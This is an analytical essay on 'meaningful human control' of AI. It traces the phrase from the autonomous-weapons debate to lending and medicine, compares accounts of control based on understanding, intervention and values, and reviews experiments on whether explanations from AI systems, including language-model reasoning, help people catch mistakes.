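# Meaningful human control of AI: understanding, intervention and the enforcement of values

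## What does "meaningful human control" mean, and what is it for?

People have meaningful human control over an automated system when they control it well enough to be rightly answerable for what it does. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that pick their own targets, and other writers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medicine, the courts and public administration. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found broad agreement on it as an ideal but no accepted definition. Writers disagree about what "well enough" requires.

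Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide loan applications and employs a reviewer to approve the refusals. The model is opaque, meaning that neither the reviewer nor the engineers who built it can tell why it produced a particular output. The bank could buy a tool that offers to explain each decision by listing the considerations that counted against the applicant, so that the reviewer might notice when the model is using his postcode as a proxy for his ethnicity. It could give her the time, authority and technical means to reverse a refusal. Or it could test the model extensively, tell her which kinds of applicant the model handles reliably, and send her only the remaining cases.

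Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. She might fully understand a refusal but have no power to reverse it, or have that power and use it without understanding the refusal. She might have a good idea from the test results of how often the model goes wrong on self-employed applicants, but not know why it turned this one down. Whether she should be held responsible for an unjust refusal depends on which of these control requires.

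### From weapons to loans

In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons, asked the British government to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Ministers had already promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But Ministry of Defence doctrine held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its sensors alone, with no human authorisation, if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes very little. It therefore asked for adequate information for the operator, including why the system has suggested a particular object as a target; a positive human action to start each attack; and accountability for the outcome.

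The phrase soon reached the United Nations. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a moratorium on such weapons in the same month. According to the Arms Control Association, civil society groups then pressed for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* describes meaningful human control as the main common ground when governments met in Geneva in May 2014, though the law and policy site Just Security recorded reservations from three states. India wanted more discussion before it accepted or rejected the principle, the United States doubted that it could serve as the key guideline, and Pakistan thought it too weak without a ban.

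Part of the phrase's appeal was its vagueness, which let states with different positions use the same words. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) call this "constructive ambiguity" in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. The phrase also let delegates avoid arguing about what an autonomous weapon is by asking the easier question of what control people should keep over any weapon. The British definition requires an autonomous weapon to understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does. The American definition covers anything that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, which arguably includes landmines.

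Article 36 (2016) acknowledged in a later background paper that "meaningful" marks a threshold that states have yet to negotiate, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that, without a clear definition, the phrase could seem to resolve the issue while meaning nothing in particular.

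The phrase soon lost some of its precision. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that one speaker might mean control over an attack and another control over a weapon. The shorter phrase was also easier to apply to other technologies. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built a philosophical theory around it, meant to cover self-driving cars as well as weapons. Liu and Xu's introduction credits these two philosophers with the concept itself, although a later part of the same chapter acknowledges Article 36's role.

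### Why a person's presence is not enough

Engineers and soldiers often describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts with no one approving its actions or supervising it. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least thirty countries with on-the-loop defences that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets on their own while an operator supervises and can switch them off. *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without a human in the loop.

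This vocabulary describes where a person is in the process, but not whether she controls anything, and campaigners saw that from the start. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum to UN delegates, Article 36 described somebody who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Horowitz and Scharre made the case well known. Their operator sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb comes on. She is in the loop, since nothing fires without her, and she could stop pressing. But she knows nothing about the target or the consequences, and her control is, in their words, "far from meaningful".

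Horowitz and Scharre compared her with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target also comes from sensors and computers, but they counted him as in control because he uses that information, and what he knows of the weapon and the situation, to judge whether the attack is lawful. They were wary of requiring much more. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their own standard requires enough information to judge whether the act is lawful, a conscious decision, and enough testing and training to make the weapon and its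 operator ready.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe further ways in which a person can be present and still lack control. She may be able to influence some parts of the process but not the morally weightier ones. Or she may have ample causal power but be psychologically unable to respond in the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. A loan reviewer with four hundred refusals to approve before lunch may lack control, as the woman under the light bulb does, even if every file is open in front of her.

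The demand for meaningful human control reflects a worry about responsibility gaps, which open when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. The idea goes back to Andreas Matthias, who wrote about machines that learn in 2004, and Robert Sparrow, who asked in 2007 who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Scharre explain that a gap could arise if people designed, tested and deployed a weapon, but a malfunction caused it to strike a target that no person chose. They point to the 2003 Iraq war, when the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

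Appointing somebody to take the blame does not obviously help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so prosecuting someone who lacked them would be unfair and would probably fail. Some people doubt that machines create any gap in responsibility. For example, *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a training card for British defence projects, compares the user of a system to the handler of a police dog. The handler may have to answer for the dog if he trained it badly or if the change that upset it was predictable, but may be blameless if the change was unpredictable.

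### What there is to understand

An AI system can be opaque to some people and not to others. When a bank declines a credit card application, the applicant often cannot find out how the system reached that decision, although the bank may know. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow opacity", and disclosure would remove it. Disclosure would do less for a large learned model, which is opaque in two further senses according to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). It is opaque in practice because it has too many connections for even a competent engineer to understand, and in principle because training produced part of the program and neither users nor developers are in a position to understand that part.

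When people say that a controller must "understand" such a system, they may have quite different objects in mind.

One is the reasons for a single decision, such as why a system singled out this applicant or that vehicle. An explanation of the decision is supposed to supply these reasons.

Another thing a person might understand is the system's general process. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), following a 2018 analysis by Lipton, distinguishes being able to follow every step from input to output, understanding the system's separate parts, and knowing which learning algorithm produced it. Knowledge of the training data also belongs here. A person can know much of this and still not understand a particular decision. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, points out that a developer can be open about the data that trained an algorithm yet be unable to explain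 one of its decisions.

Another element of control is knowing the system's capabilities, meaning what it can and cannot do and what its use may bring about. Article 36's memorandum to UN delegates gives the example of the sensor-fused shell. A commander chooses the area that the shell will search, and after launch it strikes the first object whose heat signature fits a programmed profile. That object could be an armoured vehicle, but it could also be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The commander needs to know what kinds of object fit the profile and which of them are in the area, but she hardly needs to read the code. If the area is small and the time short, she can be expected to have that knowledge.

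These kinds of understanding overlap. Someone who could follow every step the system takes for a given input would also have the reasons for that one decision. But a person can have one kind without another, and Article 36 has asked for all of them at different times. In its 2013 paper, it wanted the operator to know why the system had suggested a target. In 2016 it wanted technology whose workings practical users can understand, and also knowledge of what types of object the weapon will identify as targets. Much of the later dispute depends on which kind of understanding people mean.

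### Three accounts of control

On the understanding-based account, a person controls a system's decision only if she can know the considerations that led to it. Robbins sets out this view, though he goes on to attack the demand for explanations that rests on it. If a reviewer knows why an algorithm refused a loan, she can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the refusal. Otherwise, she cannot tell whether it was based on the applicant's skin colour or his star sign. Télécom Paris' *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* (2022) argues that explanations let people justify what they do, that justification makes responsibility possible, and that responsibility brings meaningful control. According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), users who cannot follow why a system produces an output may also be less able to respond to its errors.

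On the intervention-based account, a person controls a system if she can effectively stop, correct, override or constrain it. The British training card starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 definition, on which A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants. Even this kind of control requires some knowledge. Following the ethicist Deane Baker, the card notes that a user who cannot find an unlabelled off-switch does not control the device, though someone who knows about the switch would. The user must also be able to foresee roughly what effects her action will have. In Liu and Xu's medical example of effective intervention, when a physician disputes a diagnosis, the system must let her change it, and the changed diagnosis must take effect.

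On the value-based account, a system is under control if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and values. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the account's best-known advocates, require that the system track those reasons and the relevant facts. They also require that people can trace its actions to at least one person who understands what it can do and that she is answerable for it. The bank's model could be under control without anyone examining the individual refusal, provided that it would decide differently if the good reasons for lending were different, and that someone involved in its design or use met the tracing condition.

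### How far the accounts compete

These three answers only partly address the same question. Robbins has since analysed the phrase word by word, as Liu and Xu recount, and every word in it has several readings.

"Meaningful" may describe the human, which raises the question of who is fit to be in charge, such as a radiologist rather than a passer-by. It may describe the control, as Article 36 intended. Or it may describe what people want to control, which is whatever is meaningful in life, such as what counts as beautiful or who counts as a good candidate for a job. "Human" may refer to a style of control, one that a machine could in principle exercise if it responded to moral reasons as people do. More often it refers to a person, but that could be the designer, the operator, the individual the decision affects, or the government. The phrase also leaves open what people control, which could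 be the data that train a system, the inputs it receives, its outputs, or the settings in which anyone may use it.

Two people who disagree about "human control" may be talking about different humans. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused him so that he can contest the decision. The reviewer wants an override that works, and the bank's directors want a model that lends for the right reasons across thousands of cases. The bank could meet all three demands at once, and defenders of each account of control could all be satisfied.

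The accounts conflict again when they are applied to the same person and the same object, such as the reviewer and one particular refusal. On the understanding-based account, she does not control the refusal if she cannot learn the reasons for it. On the intervention-based account, she does if she can reverse it and foresee what will follow. On the value-based account, the refusal might be under human control even if she never saw it. These verdicts cannot all be right unless the accounts use "control" in different senses.

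### Five purposes

The philosophical literature distinguishes five purposes behind calls for meaningful human control, and each requires its own arrangement.

If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, only testing can settle what role the person should have. Errors may be rarest when she makes the final decision, or when she only decides where the system runs. In missile defence, the machine is useful because it is fast, but that speed may leave her no time to take part. To oversee a system, a person may only need to know the common ways in which it fails and when not to trust it, though someone who has to anticipate failures in a new environment may also need to know about its training data. A doctor who knows that a skin-cancer detector was trained on few dark-skinned patients can discount its result for such a patient without knowing how the detector produced it.

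When human control is meant to establish responsibility, there is more freedom about where to place the responsible person. An institution could appoint someone at almost any stage of the system's life, even arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear. That person does need enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about the decision, since otherwise their ignorance may excuse them. Arbitrary appointment is hard to reconcile with the warning that responsibility without the relevant control is unfair. It suits strict liability, which could fall on an owner who never sees a decision, much better than it suits blame. Accountability is closely related but has different requirements. It may require only that we know why the system chose one result over another, so that someone can check whether the reasons were fair or lawful. Although software cannot take the blame for a decision,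 it can sometimes meet this requirement by generating explanations.

Some people want human control for reasons of morality and dignity. They think it degrading for a machine to kill a human being, so they want another human being's decision to be the proximate cause of the death, however accurate the machine is. Amoroso and Tamburrini call a role like this "moral agency enactor" and list it beside two other human roles, "fail-safe actor" and "accountability attractor". People can have similar feelings about end-of-life decisions in hospitals.

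Democratic engagement and consent concern the people affected by a system's decisions. A prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score needs to understand enough of the process to challenge the score as it applies to him, even if the score is accurate. Where explaining each decision is not feasible, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) instead proposes published principles on what the system is meant to do and what it will not do, short letters of reasons when the stakes are high, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. Horowitz and Scharre list accountability, moral responsibility and controllability as the concerns behind the weapons debate, but nothing equivalent to democratic engagement and consent.

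The last purpose is institutional stability, for which the appearance of control may be enough. A back-up driver in an autonomous car might reassure pedestrians without making the car any safer. Abiri cites research on procedural justice that gives this idea some support. People accepted even adverse decisions more readily when authorities gave explanations they could understand. A reviewer who approved every refusal without reading it would serve this purpose as well as a careful one, as long as nobody found out. But the appearance of control makes nobody answerable, so it is hard to count it as meaningful control.

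An institution may want several of these things at once, and they can conflict. For example, a bank that cares only about wrong refusals will remove the reviewer from any class of cases in which she makes more mistakes than the model does. But an applicant who wants a person to be accountable to him will want her to keep reviewing those cases.

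## Why might control require understanding how a system decides?

If the bank's reviewer sees only a name, a sum of money and the word "declined", she has no grounds for reversing the refusal or for letting it stand. On the understanding-based account, the authority to reverse it is therefore not enough to give her control.

Robbins thinks that people rely on this reasoning whenever they insist that AI must explain itself, though he doesn't claim that it rests on the best conception of control. In steps, it runs as follows:

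1. A person controls a system's decision only if she can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it for good reason.
2. She can do that only if she can tell whether the decision rested on acceptable considerations.
3. She can tell that only if she knows which considerations contributed to the decision, which means having an explanation of it.
4. So she controls the decision only if she has an explanation of it.

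Step 1 needs the words "for good reason", because a reviewer who reversed every third refusal would be overruling the model without controlling anything.

Step 3 requires an explanation that gives the reason for a particular decision. When Robbins asks why his daughter hit her brother, he wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal, not that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at speed. Engineers can describe how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, picks a move. It simulates many continuations and plays the move that it visited most often. But that description applies to every move it makes, so it doesn't explain what was good about this one. A good track record doesn't explain a particular decision either. If a nurse asks why the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, hearing how good the surgeon is won't satisfy the nurse.

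Even a correct decision may rest on a bad reason. A chess player might find the best move because he likes the board to look balanced, but that would be no reason to trust his advice on the next move. An algorithm might label a man dangerous because of his race, and he might happen to be dangerous. A judge who knew only the label and the outcome would think the algorithm had done well, but could reject the label if told the reason for it. Cases like this are the best support for the view that control requires understanding how a system decides, because checking the result would not reveal the fault.

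The explanation is meant for the person who uses the system. If it shows that an applicant's debt-to-income ratio counted against him, a loan officer can tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal, but the applicant probably can't.

Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. If a biopsy shows that a mole is harmless, a doctor has an excellent reason to overrule an algorithm that called it malignant, however the algorithm reached its answer. The step seems true only when the person has no other way to check the output.

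### Explicability, responsibility and intervention

Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed the best-known policy version of the argument, the principle of explicability, in 2018. They compared six sets of principles for AI and found that most of the content fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. They added explicability as a fifth, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. In their view, the other four depend on it. Robbins lists similar demands from the Future of Life Institute, Google and the chief executive of Microsoft.

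Floridi and colleagues' reasons don't all support step 3. They argue from autonomy that people who choose whether to delegate a decision need "knowledge of how AI would act instead of us". A bank choosing between a model and a loan officer could get much of that knowledge by testing both on a wide range of applicants, without an explanation of any single refusal. The argument from justice comes closer to supporting step 3. To hold someone accountable for a bad outcome, we need some understanding of why it happened, so Floridi and colleagues wanted individuals to be able to get a clear explanation, especially when something had gone wrong.

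The account also draws on the knowledge condition on moral responsibility. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she had control over it and knew what she was doing. A nurse who injects poison from a vial the manufacturer mislabelled is not to blame for the patient's death. If the reviewer has no idea what a refusal is based on, she might have the same excuse.

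The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen applies similar reasoning to science. According to Peters (2024) in *Living with Uncertainty*, she holds that researchers who classify data with AI must be able to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones, because otherwise they cannot take informed responsibility for the value judgements made inside the tool. Peters replies that Koskinen overlooks how opaque humans are too.

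The knowledge condition doesn't obviously require knowing a machine's reasons, though. A driver can be responsible for running someone over without knowing how his engine works, as long as he knows what a moving car does to people. Ignorance is also no excuse when it is the person's own fault, so a reviewer who signs refusals for a year without asking how often the model is wrong can't plead that nobody told her. But sometimes the reason makes the action wrong. Refusing a loan because of an applicant's ethnicity is discrimination, while refusing it because of his debts may be fair. A reviewer who doesn't know which of these she is approving lacks the knowledge that matters for blame.

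Liu and Xu make the strongest claim of the three, that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how the system decides. In their example, an AI tool recommends a heavy sentence, and the judge can't assess the recommendation unless she knows whether it rests on the circumstances of the crime, previous convictions or something else. They accept that she needs to understand only the basis for this recommendation, not the whole model.

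Their other evidence is weaker. They write that Amazon's recruitment tool, which discriminated against women, proves that people can't control AI without transparency. Yet Amazon discovered the discrimination and stopped using the tool, so at most the case suggests that opacity delayed the discovery. They also recommend a prominent emergency pause button on surgical robots. A surgeon who sees the robot cutting in the wrong place has good reason to press it immediately and can find out why the robot erred later. The judge needs an explanation because, unlike the surgeon, she can't directly see that a sentence is wrong.

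### Robbins's three objections

Robbins first objects that the demand for explanations applies to decisions, and that a principle of explicability wrongly applies it to whatever makes them. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, because she hurt him, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. It would be strange to require that children in general be explicable. Likewise, a refused loan or a prison sentence needs an explanation whether a person or a machine decided it. Some AI principles partly reflect this by limiting the demand to decisions that significantly affect someone. But Robbins argues that once those decisions are specified, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

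Robbins's objection still restricts the bank, because he concludes that nobody should use opaque machine learning for a decision that needs an explanation. The bank could automate its lending, but only with rules that people have written and can read. He is therefore stricter about loan refusals than those who would keep the model and add an explanation tool.

His second objection is that many uses of AI carry little risk and need no explanation. AlphaGo beat the champion Ke Jie without explaining its moves, and nobody was harmed. When a fraud detector flags a card payment, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made the payment. False alarms are annoying, but she knows what she bought, so she can correct them without learning why the payment was flagged.

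A more difficult example is software that analyzes emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. According to the figures Robbins cites, it detects cardiac arrest an average of 30 seconds faster than human operators, with 93% accuracy compared to their 73%. A strict principle of explicability would forbid its use. Robbins argues that the software cannot cause harm, because someone whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than they would have been without it.

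That goes too far, as one of his own footnotes suggests. Operators might assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the software raises the alarm, and so miss one that they would have caught alone. Robbins also grants that it is very difficult to show that an algorithm carries no risk. Still, an explanation would probably do little for an operator with seconds to act. She would do better to know how often the software misses a cardiac arrest and to keep listening for signs of one herself.

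Robbins calls his third objection a catch-22. Suppose the bank spends millions on a model that is as powerful as the old one and also produces explanations for its decisions. It rejects one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It accepts another because her debts are low relative to her savings and her income is high relative to her rent. The reviewer sees that the first set of reasons is terrible and the second is good. But to judge them, the reviewer must already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that the bank could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

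He thinks an explanation of a decision is no use for control if nobody knows which considerations are acceptable. For example, a program might paint modern pictures and explain every brushstroke. There is no agreed list of considerations that justify a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanation to reject one.

### Can people recognise a bad reason without a list of good ones?

People can often evaluate an explanation of a decision even if they could not write a program to make that decision, according to Buijsman (2023) in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*. We can tell whether somebody has identified a cat correctly and on the right basis, yet we are very bad at writing down what makes something a cat. We can judge whether a driver acted for appropriate reasons, but could not fully describe how to drive. Engineers turned to machine learning because such abilities were so hard to put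 into rules.

The loan example has the same gap, even though lending seems much more rule-based. The reviewer may agree that debt, savings, income and rent are all relevant but not know how much income should offset a given amount of debt. A model can learn those weights from past loans. She can also recognise a bad consideration without having a complete list of good ones. She may never have thought to forbid the use of an applicant's height, but she can reject it as soon as she sees it in an explanation.

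The objection still holds to some extent when the reviewer can't tell whether a consideration is good or bad. Robbins imagines a diagnostic algorithm that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor would not know whether this was a real sign of the disease or an accident of the data. She would have to test it, and if it held up, doctors and conventional programs could then use it. In lending, the reviewer might learn that the model marked an applicant down for filling in the form at three in the morning. This might predict missed payments, or it might just pick out people who work night shifts. The reviewer can investigate which is true, but the explanation alone doesn't yet give her a good reason to reverse the refusal.

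In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) now writes that the whole point of machine learning is to make classifications that we struggle to make ourselves, using patterns that nobody could put into words. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the bank could just write down the rules, but it gives him a new objection: if no one can put the pattern into words, no one can check whether an explanation in words is accurate. He thinks users of explanation tools are like someone who knows no German trying to judge whether "have a nice day" is a good translation of a German sentence. Popular explanation tools score how much each input contributed to a particular output, and Robbins thinks this adds a second opaque process on top of the first.

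Engineers can check part of the translation, however. If a tool attributes the refusal to the applicant's postcode, they can change only the postcode and run the model again. Buijsman makes a similar point in reply to Durán and Jongsma, who argue that explanation tools only move the problem, because someone must then show that the tools are transparent. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, and it describes the model's behaviour correctly as far as it goes.

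A heatmap may give only a limited understanding of how a model decides. It can correctly show that the part of a photograph containing a shovel mattered to the result. But the model may have responded to a colour, a shape or some complex combination of factors, while the viewer naturally supposes that it recognised a shovel. Only experiments can settle whether such partial explanations help people catch mistakes.

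### London's argument from medicine

Another reply to the understanding-based account is that people already rely on many things they can't explain. The philosopher Alex London made this case from medicine in 2019, and Buijsman discusses it in detail. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

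Relying on theory has sometimes led to worse treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concludes that it is a mistake to put explanation ahead of accuracy when our knowledge of causes is incomplete. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it, some patients may go undiagnosed.

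Buijsman answers that treatments are not decisions. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain that she prescribed it because it has helped patients with similar symptoms and, ideally, because trials support its use. She can also give reasons for her diagnosis, which her colleagues can examine. A machine-learning model aids or replaces the doctor's decision-making, for which we normally expect reasons.

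This reply only partly succeeds. The doctor's reason for prescribing lithium is itself a track record, and a doctor who follows a well-tested model could likewise say that it has usually been right about patients like this one. London was also writing about decisions. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so doctors adjust for age, sex or other illnesses, and the basis for these judgements may be unclear. He thinks the network of associations in a doctor's head can be as inaccessible to other people as the one in the machine.

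A system with a good track record can still have learned a dangerous pattern. In one well-known case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. Using the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma.

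London replies that the network correctly predicted what it had learned to predict, which was who dies under standard care. He concludes that people should use a model only for the specific task it was validated on. That seems correct but incomplete. More testing on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the ranking, because the asthmatic patients really did survive. To see the danger, somebody had to notice how the model used asthma in its predictions, or know enough about how the hospitals treated asthmatics to check for it.

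### When accurate advice makes decisions worse

London compares the accuracy of models with that of doctors, but a hospital should care about how accurate the two are together, because when the stakes are high a model usually advises a person who then decides. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that even people who care only about outcomes therefore have a reason to want explanations.

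He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. After giving a first answer, they saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time and could then change it. They were right 53.9% of the time with this help, compared with 55.5% without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. The difference in accuracy is small, so the experiment is better evidence that people can fail to use good advice than that good advice harms them.

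A study by Dell'Acqua comes closer to showing harm. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less. They seem to have stopped paying attention because the system was good.

Buijsman's third example supports his argument less well. Among 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave answers to a business problem that were 23% worse than those of colleagues without it. A short training in how to use the model made the drop larger. GPT-4 was not very accurate on this task, so the consultants were trusting bad advice. A reliable record of its accuracy on similar tasks might have been enough to warn them.

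None of this proves that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that the usual explanation tools have brought little or no improvement in most experiments. He attributes this to the tools failing to make the systems any less opaque.

Buijsman's argument from contesting and repairing decisions depends less on those results. If a loan applicant complains that the bank used the wrong salary or overlooked a savings account, the bank can respond by disclosing the data it used. But the applicant may accept all the figures and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them, and he can't argue against reasoning he has never seen. Buijsman considers a proposal to let people suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal and test it against the system's own. He replies that nobody is sure where an opaque system's existing line runs. Even if an alternative system gave the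 applicant his loan, this would not show that the alternative was better.

Engineers who want to stop a mistake from recurring have a similar problem. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess. For subtler errors, Buijsman thinks that understanding the causes better would allow more targeted repairs. He concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, because even engineers who know the cause can often do little except retrain the system on different data. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have begun to isolate the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour and alter them directly, though the effects are not always predictable.

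### Which decisions need reasons

Buijsman asks that people be able to explain the final decision in high-stakes work, not that every system used in it be explainable. Robbins also applied the requirement to decisions, but he wanted to keep opaque models away from any decision that needs an explanation. Buijsman would let such models contribute, provided their output is not too close to the final decision.

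One system he describes helps doctors with suspected sepsis by proposing hypotheses and suggesting further tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than by estimating the patient's risk. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis entirely by the test results, which she knows how to read. In another case, a health insurer lets a model pay out claims that score above a threshold, because nobody needs an explanation for a paid claim. An employee evaluates all other claims without the model's help, so anyone whose claim is refused can get reasons from the person who refused it.

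Breast cancer screening in Sweden fits this pattern less well. In a trial there, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and the woman had further tests if either flagged it. This saved effort and improved detection. Doctors can explain the eventual diagnosis without mentioning the AI system. But if the system alone flagged the scan, the only reason anyone can give the woman for calling her back is that it did so. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a false alarm harms her.

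These arrangements suggest that step 2 of the original argument holds for some outputs but not others. A person who can check independently whether an output is right can have good reason to overrule it without knowing what it rested on. For example, she can order a biopsy, or ask the customer whether the payment was hers. Robbins contrasts outputs like these with the label "good candidate", which nobody can verify. Even if the new employee does well, someone the company turned down might have done better, and hiring committees can reasonably disagree about what should count, so people need to assess the considerations behind the label. Loan refusals are similar in one respect, since the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Decisions also need reasons when the reason itself could be what makes the decision wrong, as with discrimination, or when the person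 affected may want to contest the reasoning.

For the remaining decisions, knowing a system's capabilities may be enough, and it sometimes reveals problems that an explanation would miss. The skin-cancer detector that does badly on dark skin, for example, does not use skin colour as a reason for its decisions, as Robbins points out. A list of its reasons would therefore not reveal the problem, but test results for each group of patients would. However, the tests have to match the question that people will put to the system, as the asthma case shows, and users have to act on the results.

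That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Buijsman reports an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while people told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Part of the difficulty may be that an error rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. If the model often misjudges self-employed applicants, the bank's reviewer may do better deciding all their cases herself than guessing which refusals to reverse.

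## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

If control depends on knowing why a system made a decision, people who know the reasons should be better at telling its good decisions from its bad ones. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends that automated systems give a clear rationale for their decisions, because it can help operators judge whether the logic is sound.

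Suppose the bank buys its reviewer an explanation tool. She may feel that she understands the model better, agree with it more often, or reverse more of its wrong refusals. Only the last means that she is catching more mistakes, and the other two can happen without it. Even her overall accuracy could rise without her catching more mistakes. If the explanations persuade her to stop reversing correct refusals, she will be right more often, but no more of the wrongly refused applicants will get loans. An experiment must therefore report separately how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

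### Answers from language models

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about a problem but usually not enough to solve it. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw, respectively, the written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

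*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 American adults. Participants used a fictional language model called Theta to help them answer hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

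In the third experiment, 208 people assessed a model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*). Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score and could open two evidence documents. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Participants could then use the verdict or do more research, which is a milder step than rejecting the verdict.

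| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
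| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| | Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| | Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Palod and his co-authors conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures for written reasoning don't fully support this. People who read it accepted many more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so they got better at telling the two apart, but they caught no more mistakes than people who saw only the answer. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer caught the most mistakes. Each percentage is based on about a hundred judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests.

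Theta's explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points, even though participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, the kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

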